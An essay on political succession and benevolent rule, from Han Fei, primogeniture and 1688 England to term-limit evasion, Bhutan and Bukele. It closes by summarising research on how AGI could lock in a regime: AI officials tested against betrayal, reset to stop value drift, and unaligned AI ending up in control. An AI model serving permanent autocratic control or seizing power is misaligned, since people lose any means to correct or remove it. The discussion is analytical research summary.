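The state of Qin used many ideas from Han Fei's tradition and unified China in 221 BCE. Its first emperor died in 210 BCE. According to the traditional history, his chancellor and a palace eunuch forged an order telling the eldest son to kill himself, then gave the throne to a younger son they could control. The empire collapsed within four years. Han Fei had warned about scheming ministers, but laws designed to work under an average ruler were little help once the ministers could choose the ruler.

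### Teaching and selecting virtue

Followers of Confucius put more trust in character. They believed education could make people virtuous, and that a state should give office to those who had learned to put the public first. Imperial China eventually chose many officials by examination, but emperors still inherited the throne, so their virtue depended on their tutors. The Wanli emperor had a strict education under Zhang Juzheng, one of the ablest statesmen of the Ming dynasty. After Zhang died, the emperor disgraced him and seized his family's property.

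The political theorist Daniel Bell wants even top leaders to be selected on merit. China Books Review's *Meritocracy with Chinese characteristics* quotes his definition of political meritocracy as choosing leaders "in accordance with ability and virtue". In Bell's ideal system, people vote in local government, while examinations and reviews of past performance matter more at higher levels. Bell (2017) limits this ideal to large countries, which he thinks are much harder to govern. The legal scholar Zhang Qianfan also draws on Confucian tradition, but he argues in his exchange with Bell, *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?*, that voters should choose the leaders.

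Some critics doubt that China has such a system. In ChinaFile's *A Response to Andrew Nathan*, Bell replies to a critic who said it does not exist, and admits that the question is complicated. The National Interest's *Beijing Bull* makes a more serious objection, that the main feature of Chinese government is its leaders' unconstrained power, however the party selects them. Xi spent decades in local and provincial posts before reaching the top, then removed the limit on his own time in office. Examinations and performance reviews also measure ability better than virtue, because an ambitious official has good reason to behave well until nobody can demote him.

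### How long good rule can last

Better selection would raise the chance, *p*, that a good ruler's successor is also good. The chance of *n* good successions in a row is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 80%, the chance of ten in a row is about 11%. If *p* is 95%, the chance of fifty in a row, enough for a thousand years of twenty-year reigns, is about 8%. For an even chance of fifty in a row, *p* would have to be about 98.6%, and no known test of character is that reliable.

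But one bad ruler doesn't have to end good rule forever. Let *r* be the chance that a good ruler follows a bad one. In the long run, the share of reigns that are good, *s*, settles where good rule ends as often as it returns:

*s* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *s*) × *r*, so *s* = *r* / (*r* + 1 − *p*).

| Chance that a good ruler follows a good one (*p*) | Good reigns if *r* is 50% | Good reigns if *r* is 5% | Good reigns if *r* is 0 |
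|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 20% | None |
| 90% | 83% | 33% | None |
| 95% | 91% | 50% | None |
| 99% | 98% | 83% | None |

Recovering from bad rulers matters as much as getting good ones. Suppose a good ruler has a 90% chance of being followed by another good one, and a bad ruler has a 5% chance of being followed by a good one. Then only a third of reigns are good, and a run of bad rulers lasts 20 reigns on average, or 400 years if each reign lasts 20 years. The country could raise the share of good reigns to 83% by making good rulers ten times less likely to be followed by bad ones, or by making bad rulers ten times more likely to be followed by good ones. The second is probably easier, because people can judge a ruler better after he has governed than before.

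A country could do well even with a fairly poor method of selecting rulers. If each new ruler had a 70% chance of being good, whatever the last one was like, 70% of reigns would be good. That is more than twice the share in the country where *p* is 90% and *r* is 5%.

The model counts reigns rather than years. If *p* is 90% and *r* is 50%, but bad rulers last twice as long as good ones, good rulers govern only 71% of the time. The model also has only two kinds of ruler, good and bad, although Han Fei was probably right that most are average. Within the bad group, an idle emperor counts as just as harmful as Mao.

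In practice, *p* and *r* can change. A good ruler might train several possible successors, while a bad one might kill or exile the people most likely to repair the damage. A coup or revolution might also remove a bad ruler early. The model also doesn't count the harm done during a succession, which may involve a civil war even if the rulers before and after it are both good.

### The danger of naming an heir

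Wars over succession were common when European monarchs died, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022). A ruler can make one less likely by naming an heir, but this creates a new danger for him.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes a ruler's dilemma over succession. If there is no heir, his supporters can't be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after he dies, so they prepare for a struggle and may even attempt a coup while he is alive. An heir gives them someone to unite around, but he also has the most to gain from the ruler's death, and people at court will start seeking his favour. Political scientists call this the *crown-prince problem*. Han Fei warned kings about it more than 2,000 years ago.

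A ruler is safer with a young heir than an old one, because a young heir can expect a longer reign if he waits. Suppose a ruler has 15 years left to live, he and his possible heirs will all die at the same age, and a coup has a 50% chance of success. A son who is 22 years younger will reign for 22 years if he waits. A successful coup now would give him 37 years, so he can expect 18.5 years on average from attempting one, and he waits. A brother who is 10 years younger would reign for 10 years if he waited but can expect 12.5 years from a coup, so he attempts one.

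Most modern autocrats avoid naming a formal heir. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, Ethan Lee (2026) found that autocracies had a formal successor only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023. He argues that naming one usually makes a ruler less safe, partly because those passed over may strike before the heir grows stronger.

One of his cases is Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, in November 2017. The dismissal seemed to clear the way for Mugabe's wife to succeed him. The army took control within ten days, and Mnangagwa became president.

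### Sons, brothers and elections

Kokkonen and Sundell tested how much succession rules mattered, using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Under *primogeniture*, the eldest son inherited the throne. Under *agnatic seniority*, it went to the ruler's next brother. In elective monarchies, a small elite chose the ruler, usually from the royal family.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
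|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs overthrown by domestic enemies | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Even within countries that changed their succession rules, a monarch's risk of being overthrown was about 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison reduces the concern that primogeniture looks more useful than it was because strong kings may have found it easier to adopt. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that a later study of 27 monarchies also linked primogeniture to fewer civil wars at successions.

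Primogeniture may have helped states survive too. Of the 19 states that used it throughout the period, 10 still existed at the end, and foreign conquest destroyed only one of the others. All 11 states that never used it lost their independence. But the benefit took time to appear. In the 11th and 12th centuries, foreign enemies removed more rulers in states with primogeniture than elsewhere, perhaps because those states more often had inexperienced or incompetent kings.

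Rousseau thought people had accepted the risk of "children, monstrosities, or imbeciles" on the throne to avoid disputes over who should be king. Primogeniture made succession more peaceful, but it did nothing to select kinder or wiser rulers. It may even have made it harder to recover from a bad king, since it protected bad kings as well as good ones from being overthrown.

### Dynasties and growth

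A ruler who expects his son to succeed him may govern better for the son's sake. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) tested this idea of Olson's on leaders in 197 countries between 1874 and 2004. They counted leaders as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, which was true of 6.4% of them. They also measured how far courts, legislatures or other groups could constrain a leader.

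| Average annual growth | Weak constraints | Strong constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary leaders | 1.92% | 1.50% |
| Other leaders | 0.89% | 1.94% |

The difference in growth under strong constraints is small enough to be due to chance. Where constraints were weak, economies grew faster under hereditary leaders, and the gap widened to about 1.8 percentage points a year after Besley and Reynal-Querol adjusted for income, the period and lasting differences between countries.

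Their explanation is an unwritten bargain in which the people who choose the ruler accept his child as long as the family governs well. Dynasties did tend to lose power after poor economic growth. A dynasty's average chance of losing power in a given year was 4.7%, and it was 2.6 percentage points higher when growth over the previous five years was one percentage point lower.

That result suggests another explanation for the faster growth. If ruling families tend to lose power when the economy is weak, sons will mostly inherit in countries that are already doing well. Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against treating their results as proof of cause and effect. Averages also obscure failures such as the Duvaliers in Haiti.

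Even if the bargain works, it doesn't require benevolence, because a selfish father may want his son to inherit. Countries with strong constraints also grew at about 2% a year without needing a ruling family to keep a bargain.

### Rome's adopted emperors

Between 96 and 180 CE, Rome had a famous run of five good emperors: Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius. Each of the first four adopted his successor as his son. The 18th-century historian Edward Gibbon thought that people had never been happier or more prosperous than in this period.

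The adoptions were less high-minded than they sound. After his guards mutinied and trapped him in his palace, Nerva adopted Trajan, whose army on the German frontier gave him protection. Trajan supposedly adopted Hadrian on his deathbed, but some people suspected that Trajan's wife had arranged it. Soon afterward, the Senate had four former consuls executed. Hadrian's first choice of heir died, so he adopted Antoninus on condition that Antoninus adopt Marcus and another boy, Lucius Verus. Hadrian also forced his elderly brother-in-law and the man's grandson, a possible rival, to die.

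None of the four emperors who adopted a successor had a living son at the time. Marcus Aurelius had one, Commodus, and made him co-emperor at 15. Commodus began to rule alone at 18, when Marcus died in 180. He left much of the government to favourites, executed senators and fought as a gladiator, until conspirators had him strangled in 192. His replacement, Pertinax, tried to restore discipline, but the guards killed him within three months and sold the throne to the highest bidder, and a civil war followed.

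Marcus may have had no safe alternative. If he had adopted someone else, any discontented general could have rebelled in Commodus's name, so the new heir might have had to kill Commodus to be secure.

Four good successions in a row are also weak evidence that adoption works. If each had an 80% chance of going well, all four would go well about 41% of the time, and Gibbon picked the best stretch of several centuries. And our view of these emperors comes largely from the Roman upper class. The people of Judaea, where Hadrian's army killed enormous numbers while putting down a revolt, would have judged him differently.

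### Singapore's party

Singapore's leaders have handed over power three times since 1959, always within the People's Action Party. Goh Chok Tong succeeded Lee Kuan Yew, Fukuyama's example of a good "emperor", in 1990. Lee's son, Lee Hsien Loong, took over in 2004, and Lawrence Wong followed in 2024.

The departing leader did not simply pick his replacement, as a Roman emperor could. Younger ministers chose Goh, although Lee Kuan Yew had preferred another minister, Tony Tan. The party later chose Heng Swee Keat to follow Lee Hsien Loong, but Heng stepped aside in 2021. A retired minister then privately consulted 19 senior figures, and 15 named Wong as their first choice.

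These people had worked with the candidates for years and would have to serve under the winner, so they had the knowledge and the motive to choose carefully. The men they passed over could expect to keep good careers, and the departing prime ministers stayed in the cabinet, so nobody had to seize power to be safe. A ruler who has weakened his party can't leave his country this kind of arrangement, which may help explain the crises that Geddes and colleagues linked to the deaths of very powerful dictators.

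Party successions can be peaceful without producing good rulers, and three handovers are a short record. If each had an 80% chance of going well, all three would go well about half the time. Lee Kuan Yew stayed in the cabinet after the first two, and only the third, to Wong, came after his death. The party has never had to remove a prime minister who governed disastrously, so its record provides some evidence about *p* but almost none about *r*.

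## Can a benevolent ruler bind successors?

A ruler who can't count on a good successor can try to limit the damage a bad one could do. He might write a constitution, give judges secure jobs or cap how long a president can serve. But these limits also slow down good successors.

Suppose a good ruler with unlimited power does the people 100 units of good, and a bad one does 100 units of harm. With limits, a good ruler does only 80 units of good, but a bad one does no harm. If *p* is the chance that a successor is good, the expected benefit is 200*p* − 100 with unlimited power and 80*p* with limits. Limits are better unless *p* is above about 83%, and few rulers have good reason to be that confident in a successor.

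Making the limits last is harder than choosing them. A king strong enough to ban imprisonment without trial usually leaves his heir strong enough to lift the ban. In 1969 the king of Bhutan, Jigme Dorji Wangchuck, persuaded the national assembly to hold a vote of confidence in him every three years. The assembly abolished the vote in 1973, the year after he died.

### Promises without an enforcer

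Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that the Coase theorem doesn't apply to politics, because no outside authority can enforce a contract against the people who control the state. According to the theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will agree on whatever makes them richest in total, whoever starts out with the legal rights. If this were true of politics, even a greedy ruler would choose good policies and bargain for a share of the gains.

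Suppose a country produces 60 a year under a ruler who takes half, and would produce 100 if people knew that nobody would seize what they built. The citizens could pay him 40 a year to give up power and keep 60 for themselves, so both sides would get more than the 30 they get now. But he can't trust them to keep paying once he has lost power. The same commitment problem stops people who gain from development from buying off old rulers. If he keeps power and only promises to take less, the citizens can't trust him to keep that promise.

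A benevolent ruler doesn't need the payment, so he could give up power without it. If he stays, people still have reason to doubt his promises, because kindness can itself be a motive for breaking them. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, notes that even rulers who want to maximise social welfare have an incentive to default on government debt. Suppose a ruler borrows 100 to build a harbour and owes 110 a year later. The taxes needed to repay it would discourage work and cost the public another 20. If he defaults, lenders lose 110 but taxpayers save 130, so a ruler who counts everyone equally will default. Lenders who foresee this won't lend, so the harbour won't be built.

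A ruler might repay his debts even if no one can force him to, to protect his reputation and be able to borrow again. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that reputation isn't enough when a war threatens a ruler's survival, because he then has a short time horizon, like Olson's insecure autocrat. A benevolent ruler might default too if he thought the enemy would govern terribly.

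*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory experiment in which groups did better when players had more ways to make binding promises, even if they had to redistribute power to use them.

### England after 1688

England is North and Weingast's main example of a country that solved this problem. The early Stuart kings often borrowed by threatening lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for a year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders had to wait until 1628. His grandson James II rewrote town charters to keep his opponents out of Parliament, then turned on his own supporters, and a coalition of both groups drove him out in 1688.

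William III and Mary II took the throne on new terms. The Crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes, Parliament could check how the money was spent, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast think these limits lasted because both sides had reasons to keep them. The Crown knew that its opponents had removed two kings within 40 years, and Parliament gave William enough tax revenue to fight the major war he badly wanted against France. Parliament couldn't easily act as the Stuart kings had, because it shared control of spending with the Crown and faced independent courts.

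Lenders seem to have noticed the difference. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

Critics doubt that the new limits caused the fall in interest rates. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection.

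Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are a poor test. A higher rate makes an untrustworthy king more likely to default, so a careful lender will instead lend him less or for a shorter time. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but had £29.6 million by 1715.

Cox also emphasises a different limit on the king, Parliament's control of his revenue. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life, but at first it gave William the customs duties for only six months at a time. By Cox's calculation, the share of royal revenue that Parliament could threaten to cut off rose from 7% to 69%. Parliament could therefore punish a king without another revolution, and it later used this power to force out ministers. Cox thinks this power was more useful than the threat to depose the king.

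Stasavage argues that the limits worked only when allies of the government's lenders controlled them. The Whig party was allied with these lenders, while many Tories disliked the new Bank of England. The Bank's share price fell by 20% between July and November 1710, as the Tories took over the ministry and won a large majority in the House of Commons. Stasavage estimates that interest rates on government loans were about 2 percentage points lower when Whigs controlled both houses than when Tories did, although he had few loans to compare.

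There is therefore good evidence that the settlement let the government borrow much more, but weaker evidence that it made borrowing cheaper. Benevolence had little to do with the settlement. North and Weingast stress that Parliament's side forced the limits on the Crown, often violently, and that the Crown might have won with a standing army.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Parliament had the means and the motive to enforce the limits on the Crown. Ordinary citizens may be able to enforce such limits only if enough of them act together, which Weingast treats as a coordination problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997).

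Suppose a ruler needs the support of either the farmers or the merchants to stay in power, and he seizes property worth 4 from the merchants. If both groups protest, at a cost of 1 each, he has to give it back. If only the merchants protest, they lose the 4 and the cost of protesting. The farmers have lost nothing, so they are tempted to stay at home. But if they don't help the merchants now, the merchants won't help them later. Paying 1 now to prevent a loss of 4 is worthwhile for the farmers if they think their chance of being next is more than 25%.

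Both groups must also think the ruler has broken the rules. If each independently has a 60% chance of regarding a new tax as unlawful, both will do so only 36% of the time. If a rule is so clear that each group has a 95% chance of recognising a breach, both will recognise it about 90% of the time. A ruler who expects a united protest probably won't break the rule, so the rule can hold for years without anyone having to defend it.

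Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, asks what gives institutions their strength when no outsider can enforce them. In his model, a ruler may stop gathering power well short of the maximum because the opposition would fight if she went past a certain point. Several stopping points could work, as long as both sides expect each other to respect the same one. If they suspect each other's intentions, they may fight even though a peaceful arrangement was possible. A founder who writes down a clear limit and obeys it in public could help people form the same expectations.

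### How presidents get around term limits

Term limits are among the clearest rules in any constitution, since almost anyone can tell when a leader has reached one. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011) found that leaders of well-established democracies nearly always obey term limits, and think the limits' clarity probably makes them easier to enforce.

Elsewhere, presidents are much less reliable. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied 106 countries with term limits from 2000 onwards. About a third of the presidents who reached their term limit tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. About a third of those who tried failed, so a little over a fifth of all who reached their limit stayed past it.

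None of them simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, but presidents also used other methods, sometimes in combination.

| Method | Example | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | Álvaro Uribe, Colombia | 40% of the time |
| Write a new constitution and start counting again | Alberto Fujimori, Peru | Never |
| Have friendly judges reinterpret the limit | Evo Morales, Bolivia | Once |
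| Find a loyal successor and govern through him | Vladimir Putin, Russia | About two-thirds of the time |

Courts gave little protection. Only Colombia's constitutional court stopped a president, blocking Uribe's attempt to win a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay in office.

Most of the failed attempts met widespread popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament. This fits Weingast's argument, because everyone can see an attempt to amend the constitution and know when to protest, while a court ruling on how to count terms is easier to miss.

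Versteeg and colleagues' figures may understate how well term limits work, because they leave out presidents who wanted to stay but never seriously tried. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted he had wanted to stay but knew an attempt would fail. But some presidents who left on time may have been happy to go.

Dixon and Landau (2020) suggest in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents with authoritarian ambitions are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return after a break. Their rivals can grow stronger during the break. But a president who plans to return has a reason to install a loyal placeholder, as Putin did, and then the break may not weaken him much.

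### A popular president in El Salvador

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019, when the constitution banned consecutive terms. Since 2022 his government has arrested more than 80,000 people under emergency powers, and the murder rate has fallen to a small fraction of its former level. Bukele has acknowledged that thousands of those arrested were innocent and have since gone free, but he remains very popular.

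Nayib Bukele's allies in El Salvador's legislature replaced the country's top constitutional judges in 2021, and the new judges soon ruled that he could run again. He won about 85% of the vote in 2024. Constitutional amendments still needed the approval of two successive legislatures, which gave voters a chance to intervene. In January 2025 his allies changed the rule so that a single legislature could amend the constitution. On 31 July they voted 57 to 3 to abolish the limit on re-election and lengthen presidential terms from five years to six.

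Bukele is the favourite to win the next election, on 28 February 2027, according to Prensa Libre's *Elecciones en El Salvador 2027* (2026). Diario Co Latino's *Bukele busca quedarse en el poder hasta 2033* (2026) reports that he registered in November 2026 for a term that would last until 2033. The electoral authorities have accepted his candidacy, and he has told Salvadorans that "we need six more years", according to El Mostrador's *Bukele dice que “necesitamos seis años más” en el poder* (2026). In August, Colón and Ramazzini's *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (2026) found only two opposition candidates, whose parties were together expected to win less than 3% of the vote.

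Bukele's allies controlled the legislature and the courts, so only the voters were left to defend the term limit, and most of them wanted him to stay. Ginsburg and colleagues describe term limits as a way for a country to restrict its own ability to keep a popular leader. But a leader's popularity weakens the resistance that usually makes these limits hold.

Bukele was still defending indefinite re-election in July 2026, as Panamá América's *Nayib Bukele busca tercer mandato y defiende reelección indefinida* (2026) reports. In 2025 he had argued that most developed countries let their heads of government run as often as they like. That is true of countries with prime ministers, such as Britain, but a prime minister's own party can remove them between elections, as the Conservatives removed Thatcher. Bukele's party depends too heavily on him to check him in the same way.

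Nayib Bukele may sincerely believe that the gangs would return without him. Even if he is right today, Salvadorans will find it harder to remove him if he later turns out to be wrong.

### The king who insisted on elections

King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan gave up power that most people wanted him to keep. He was the son of the king whose confidence vote the assembly had abolished. In 1998 he handed the daily work of government to ministers elected by the assembly, and asked it to take back the power to remove him. In 2001 he ordered work to begin on a constitution. When he presented the draft around the country, many people begged him to go on ruling. He argued that Bhutan shouldn't depend on one person who held power by birth. He abdicated in favour of his son in December 2006, at 51.

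In 2007 officials in Bhutan held practice elections with imaginary parties named after colours. The yellow party, which stood for tradition and used the king's colour, won 46 of the 47 seats. Real parliamentary elections followed in 2008. The new constitution requires a king to retire at 65 and allows parliament to remove him if voters agree in a referendum.

Bhutan's limits on elected governments have worked well. Voters replaced the governing party in 2013, 2018 and the election that ended in January 2024, and each time the losers left office peacefully. The current prime minister, Tshering Tobgay, governed from 2013 to 2018, lost power, and returned in 2024.

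The limits on the king have not been seriously tested, because nobody has yet had to stop a king who refused to obey the constitution. The present king is popular, and since 2023 he has led plans for Gelephu Mindfulness City, a special region with its own legal system.

The former king's benevolence also had limits. In the early 1990s, his government drove out or frightened away about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people from the south, roughly a sixth of the population. Many spent years in refugee camps in Nepal, and they had no vote in the new democracy.

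His reform still lasted longer than his father's. The 1969 confidence vote let the assembly remove a king, but its members revered the monarchy and had little motive to do so. Political parties that compete for office have a much stronger motive to defend elections. He also left the throne early enough for politicians and voters to practise the new system while his family's prestige still protected it.

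### Rules made for knaves

Anyone designing such limits has to decide how much to trust the people who will live under them. In an essay of the 1740s, the Scottish philosopher David Hume recommended writing constitutions on the maxim that "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He didn't believe everyone was a knave, but he thought people were less honest in politics than in private life, because a politician who helps his party can count on its approval even when he behaves badly.

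The economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that rules written as if everyone were dishonest can make people behave worse. An official who takes pride in his honesty may care less about it if every rule treats him as a thief, an effect economists call *crowding out*. Frey accepted that a country needs laws against abuse, but thought they should convey a basic trust in citizens.

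Crowding out does happen in some settings. Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the question included compensation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied nurseries in Israel that began fining parents for collecting their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the nurseries dropped the fine.

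These studies are about ordinary people facing payments and small fines, so they provide little evidence about whether a president would behave worse if judges could overrule him. Frey also cited evidence that Swiss people evade less tax in cantons (states) that give them more say through direct democracy. But direct democracy lets voters overrule politicians, so trusting citizens in those cantons means limiting the people who govern them, which Hume would have approved of.

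Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment with officials on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, supports Hume more clearly. When officials knew that a government audit was certain, rather than about 4% likely, the share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points. The audits may have made some honest officials resentful, but any such effect was smaller than the benefit.

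Crowding out is therefore a reason to choose limits carefully rather than to avoid them. A ban on cancelling elections doesn't stop an honest ruler from doing anything he would want to do, whereas requiring him to get approval for small purchases might wear down his public spirit and would do little to stop a tyrant.

### What a benevolent founder can add

Once limits work, they can partly replace benevolence, although kindness would still help people with little political influence, such as refugees or prisoners.

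Benevolence is more useful before limits on a ruler's power exist. A secure autocrat can create them peacefully, but he usually has little selfish reason to do so. England got its limits without a benevolent king, after a civil war, a failed republic and a revolution. Bhutan avoided such violence and upheaval because its king was willing to give up power before anyone could force him to. One small country is too little evidence to tell how often this will work, and few rulers are willing to try it.

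A founder also has to accept the limits himself. If they apply only after his death, his successor will be the first to test them, and the people meant to enforce them will have had no practice. The founder should restrict how his successors use power but leave them free to change his policies. If Nyerere had made collective farming impossible to abolish, his successor could not have repaired the damage it did.

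Even a careful founder can't guarantee that limits on his successors will last, since a later leader may win over the voters and then replace the judges. The founder's best protection is to leave behind several groups that would each lose something if the limits disappeared, such as rival parties that hope to win the next election. This is easiest while people still trust him, but that is also when they are least likely to think they need protection from his successors.

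## Rule without a natural end

No regime has lasted forever, so people under a cruel one could hope that it would eventually fall. Some people who study the long-term future worry that advanced AI could help a regime survive for thousands or even millions of years. A good ruler would then never have to hand power to a worse one, but the subjects of a bad ruler might never recover.

### What has ended regimes

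Totalitarian regimes are autocracies that try to make everyone completely subservient to the state. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes three ways they have usually ended. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge after four. Opponents at home have overthrown other regimes. Some regimes softened or collapsed after a change of leader, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. But none of these is certain to happen. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice.

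*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) adds that new technology can change what people believe, as the printing press did when it helped spread Protestantism. Outsiders can also change a regime without conquering it. Japan almost gave up guns while it was isolated, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Some rulers have tried to make their ideas outlast them. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

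It is unclear how much a ruler's death matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. That makes sense if most dictators lose power to rivals within a few years, as Svolik's data suggest. A cure for ageing would mainly help the few who had already made themselves safe from rivals.

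### Caplan's warning

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession has mattered a great deal for totalitarian regimes. He summarised his argument on the website Econlib (2005) while writing *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he had, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan attributes this softening to the existence of free and prosperous neighbours. He argues that a totalitarian state will fall dangerously far behind such countries unless its future leaders learn about them, but leaders who do may stop believing in their own system.

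A reader's comment in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* raises the question of why Stalin's successors gave up ruthless repression if it keeps a regime in power. They may have been responding to Western prosperity, or they may have wanted to be safe from one another after years of fearing that Stalin would kill them. If safety was the main reason, successors might soften a regime even in a world with no free countries left.

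Caplan considers world government the greatest political danger because it would have no neighbours. According to an earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he worries that fear of climate change or engineered diseases could lead countries to unite and watch their citizens closely. Fascists and communists also told people that a grave danger required great sacrifices. Better surveillance and longer lives for leaders would make such a regime more stable.

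Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He also described how certain conditions would change his estimate.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic tests for personality become cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use them | 3% |
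| The same tests exist, but governments regulate them extensively | 10% |

If the world could end up only with one country or with at least as many as it had then, his overall figure would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. He called his own estimate guesswork and told Econlib (2008) readers that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

80,000 Hours makes a similarly rough estimate for about the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%.

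That seems far below Caplan's 5%, but a risk of 0.3% in each of ten centuries would add up to about 3%. The two estimates also cover different events, since Caplan's requires a world government, while the other includes a regime that permanently controls one large country. The 5% chance of success in the second estimate is especially uncertain, because it partly reflects an expectation that the rest of the world would resist. If it were 50%, the total risk for the century would be about 3%.

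### How AI could preserve a regime

Finnveden and colleagues base their argument on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

They start with how a regime could record its founder's values. A founder can't write down an answer to every future question, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, a regime could store an entire mind and ask it. The mind might be a detailed computer copy of the founder's brain, if such copies become possible, or an AI that had questioned him at length about difficult cases.

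Computers can protect a stored mind from damage by comparing several copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of containing an error at a particular point, and the errors are independent, most of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and most of five about 0.001% of the time. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would keep copies all over the world.

The regime would also need officials who carried out the founder's values. Human officials have their own aims, so a general may refuse to fire on a crowd or may seize power himself. AI systems could eventually replace all human officials. Before giving an AI any authority, the regime could test it in many simulated crises, including some that offered it a chance to betray the regime. It might also be able to inspect the AI's reasoning directly.

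Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem known as *alignment*. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would only have to solve a fairly easy version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because the regime could stop anyone else from using a faster but less reliable system. Its values would only have to be close to the founder's, because it would never have to pass them on to an imperfect successor.

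A loyal AI's values might still change as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could start an unaltered copy of the original AI for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. The regime could also regularly reset the systems that did routine work, or have many of them vote. A very cautious regime could even ban philosophy or halt technological progress, so that its AI never faced a question that might change its values.

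Suppose the regime already had too much military and economic power for anyone to challenge. With machines as its workers, soldiers and police, it wouldn't have to fear strikes or mutinies. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle other planets. Keeping spare equipment in many places and having energy sources that didn't depend on sunlight would help it survive natural disasters.

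A regime wouldn't need all of this at the beginning. If it could secure itself for a few decades, it could use that time to secure itself for centuries.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that rule without a natural end is possible, not that it is likely. They are confident that a regime could preserve a record of its values and that a dominant regime could defend itself. They are less sure that its AI could carry out those values without drifting from them. They think a regime lasting millions of years on Earth is especially feasible, because it could give up growth and new technology. Even a trillion-year society, they think, is more likely to be possible than not, unless it meets aliens. They expect that if people build powerful AI without solving alignment, the AI will end up in control. A human ruler's intentions would then make no difference.

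The regime would first have to become dominant, either by defeating its rivals or by persuading most of the world's major powers to support it. Agreement would involve a familiar commitment problem, because a country that disarmed could not make the others keep their promises. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival countries could jointly design an AI to carry out a compromise and give it the military power to enforce it. Such an AI would be the kind of outside enforcer that Acemoglu said politics lacks. But every country would have to trust that nobody had secretly built the AI to favour someone else.

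People might also use the same lock-in methods to guarantee basic rights, or to ensure that voters could always change their government.

### Digital control today

Today's autocrats have much weaker tools, and it is hard to tell how much these help them stay in power. Museveni kept power after the internet shutdown of January 2026, but he had already won six elections. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet during student protests in July 2024, and she fled the country the next month. Nepal's elected government blocked most large social media platforms in September 2025, and protests forced out the prime minister within days.

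An internet shutdown can backfire because it shows that the government is worried and angers people who had no interest in politics. Surveillance that quietly identifies organisers avoids both problems. But rich and secure governments can afford more surveillance and would probably last longer anyway, so it is hard to tell how much it helps them. Phones and encrypted messages also help governments' opponents to organise.

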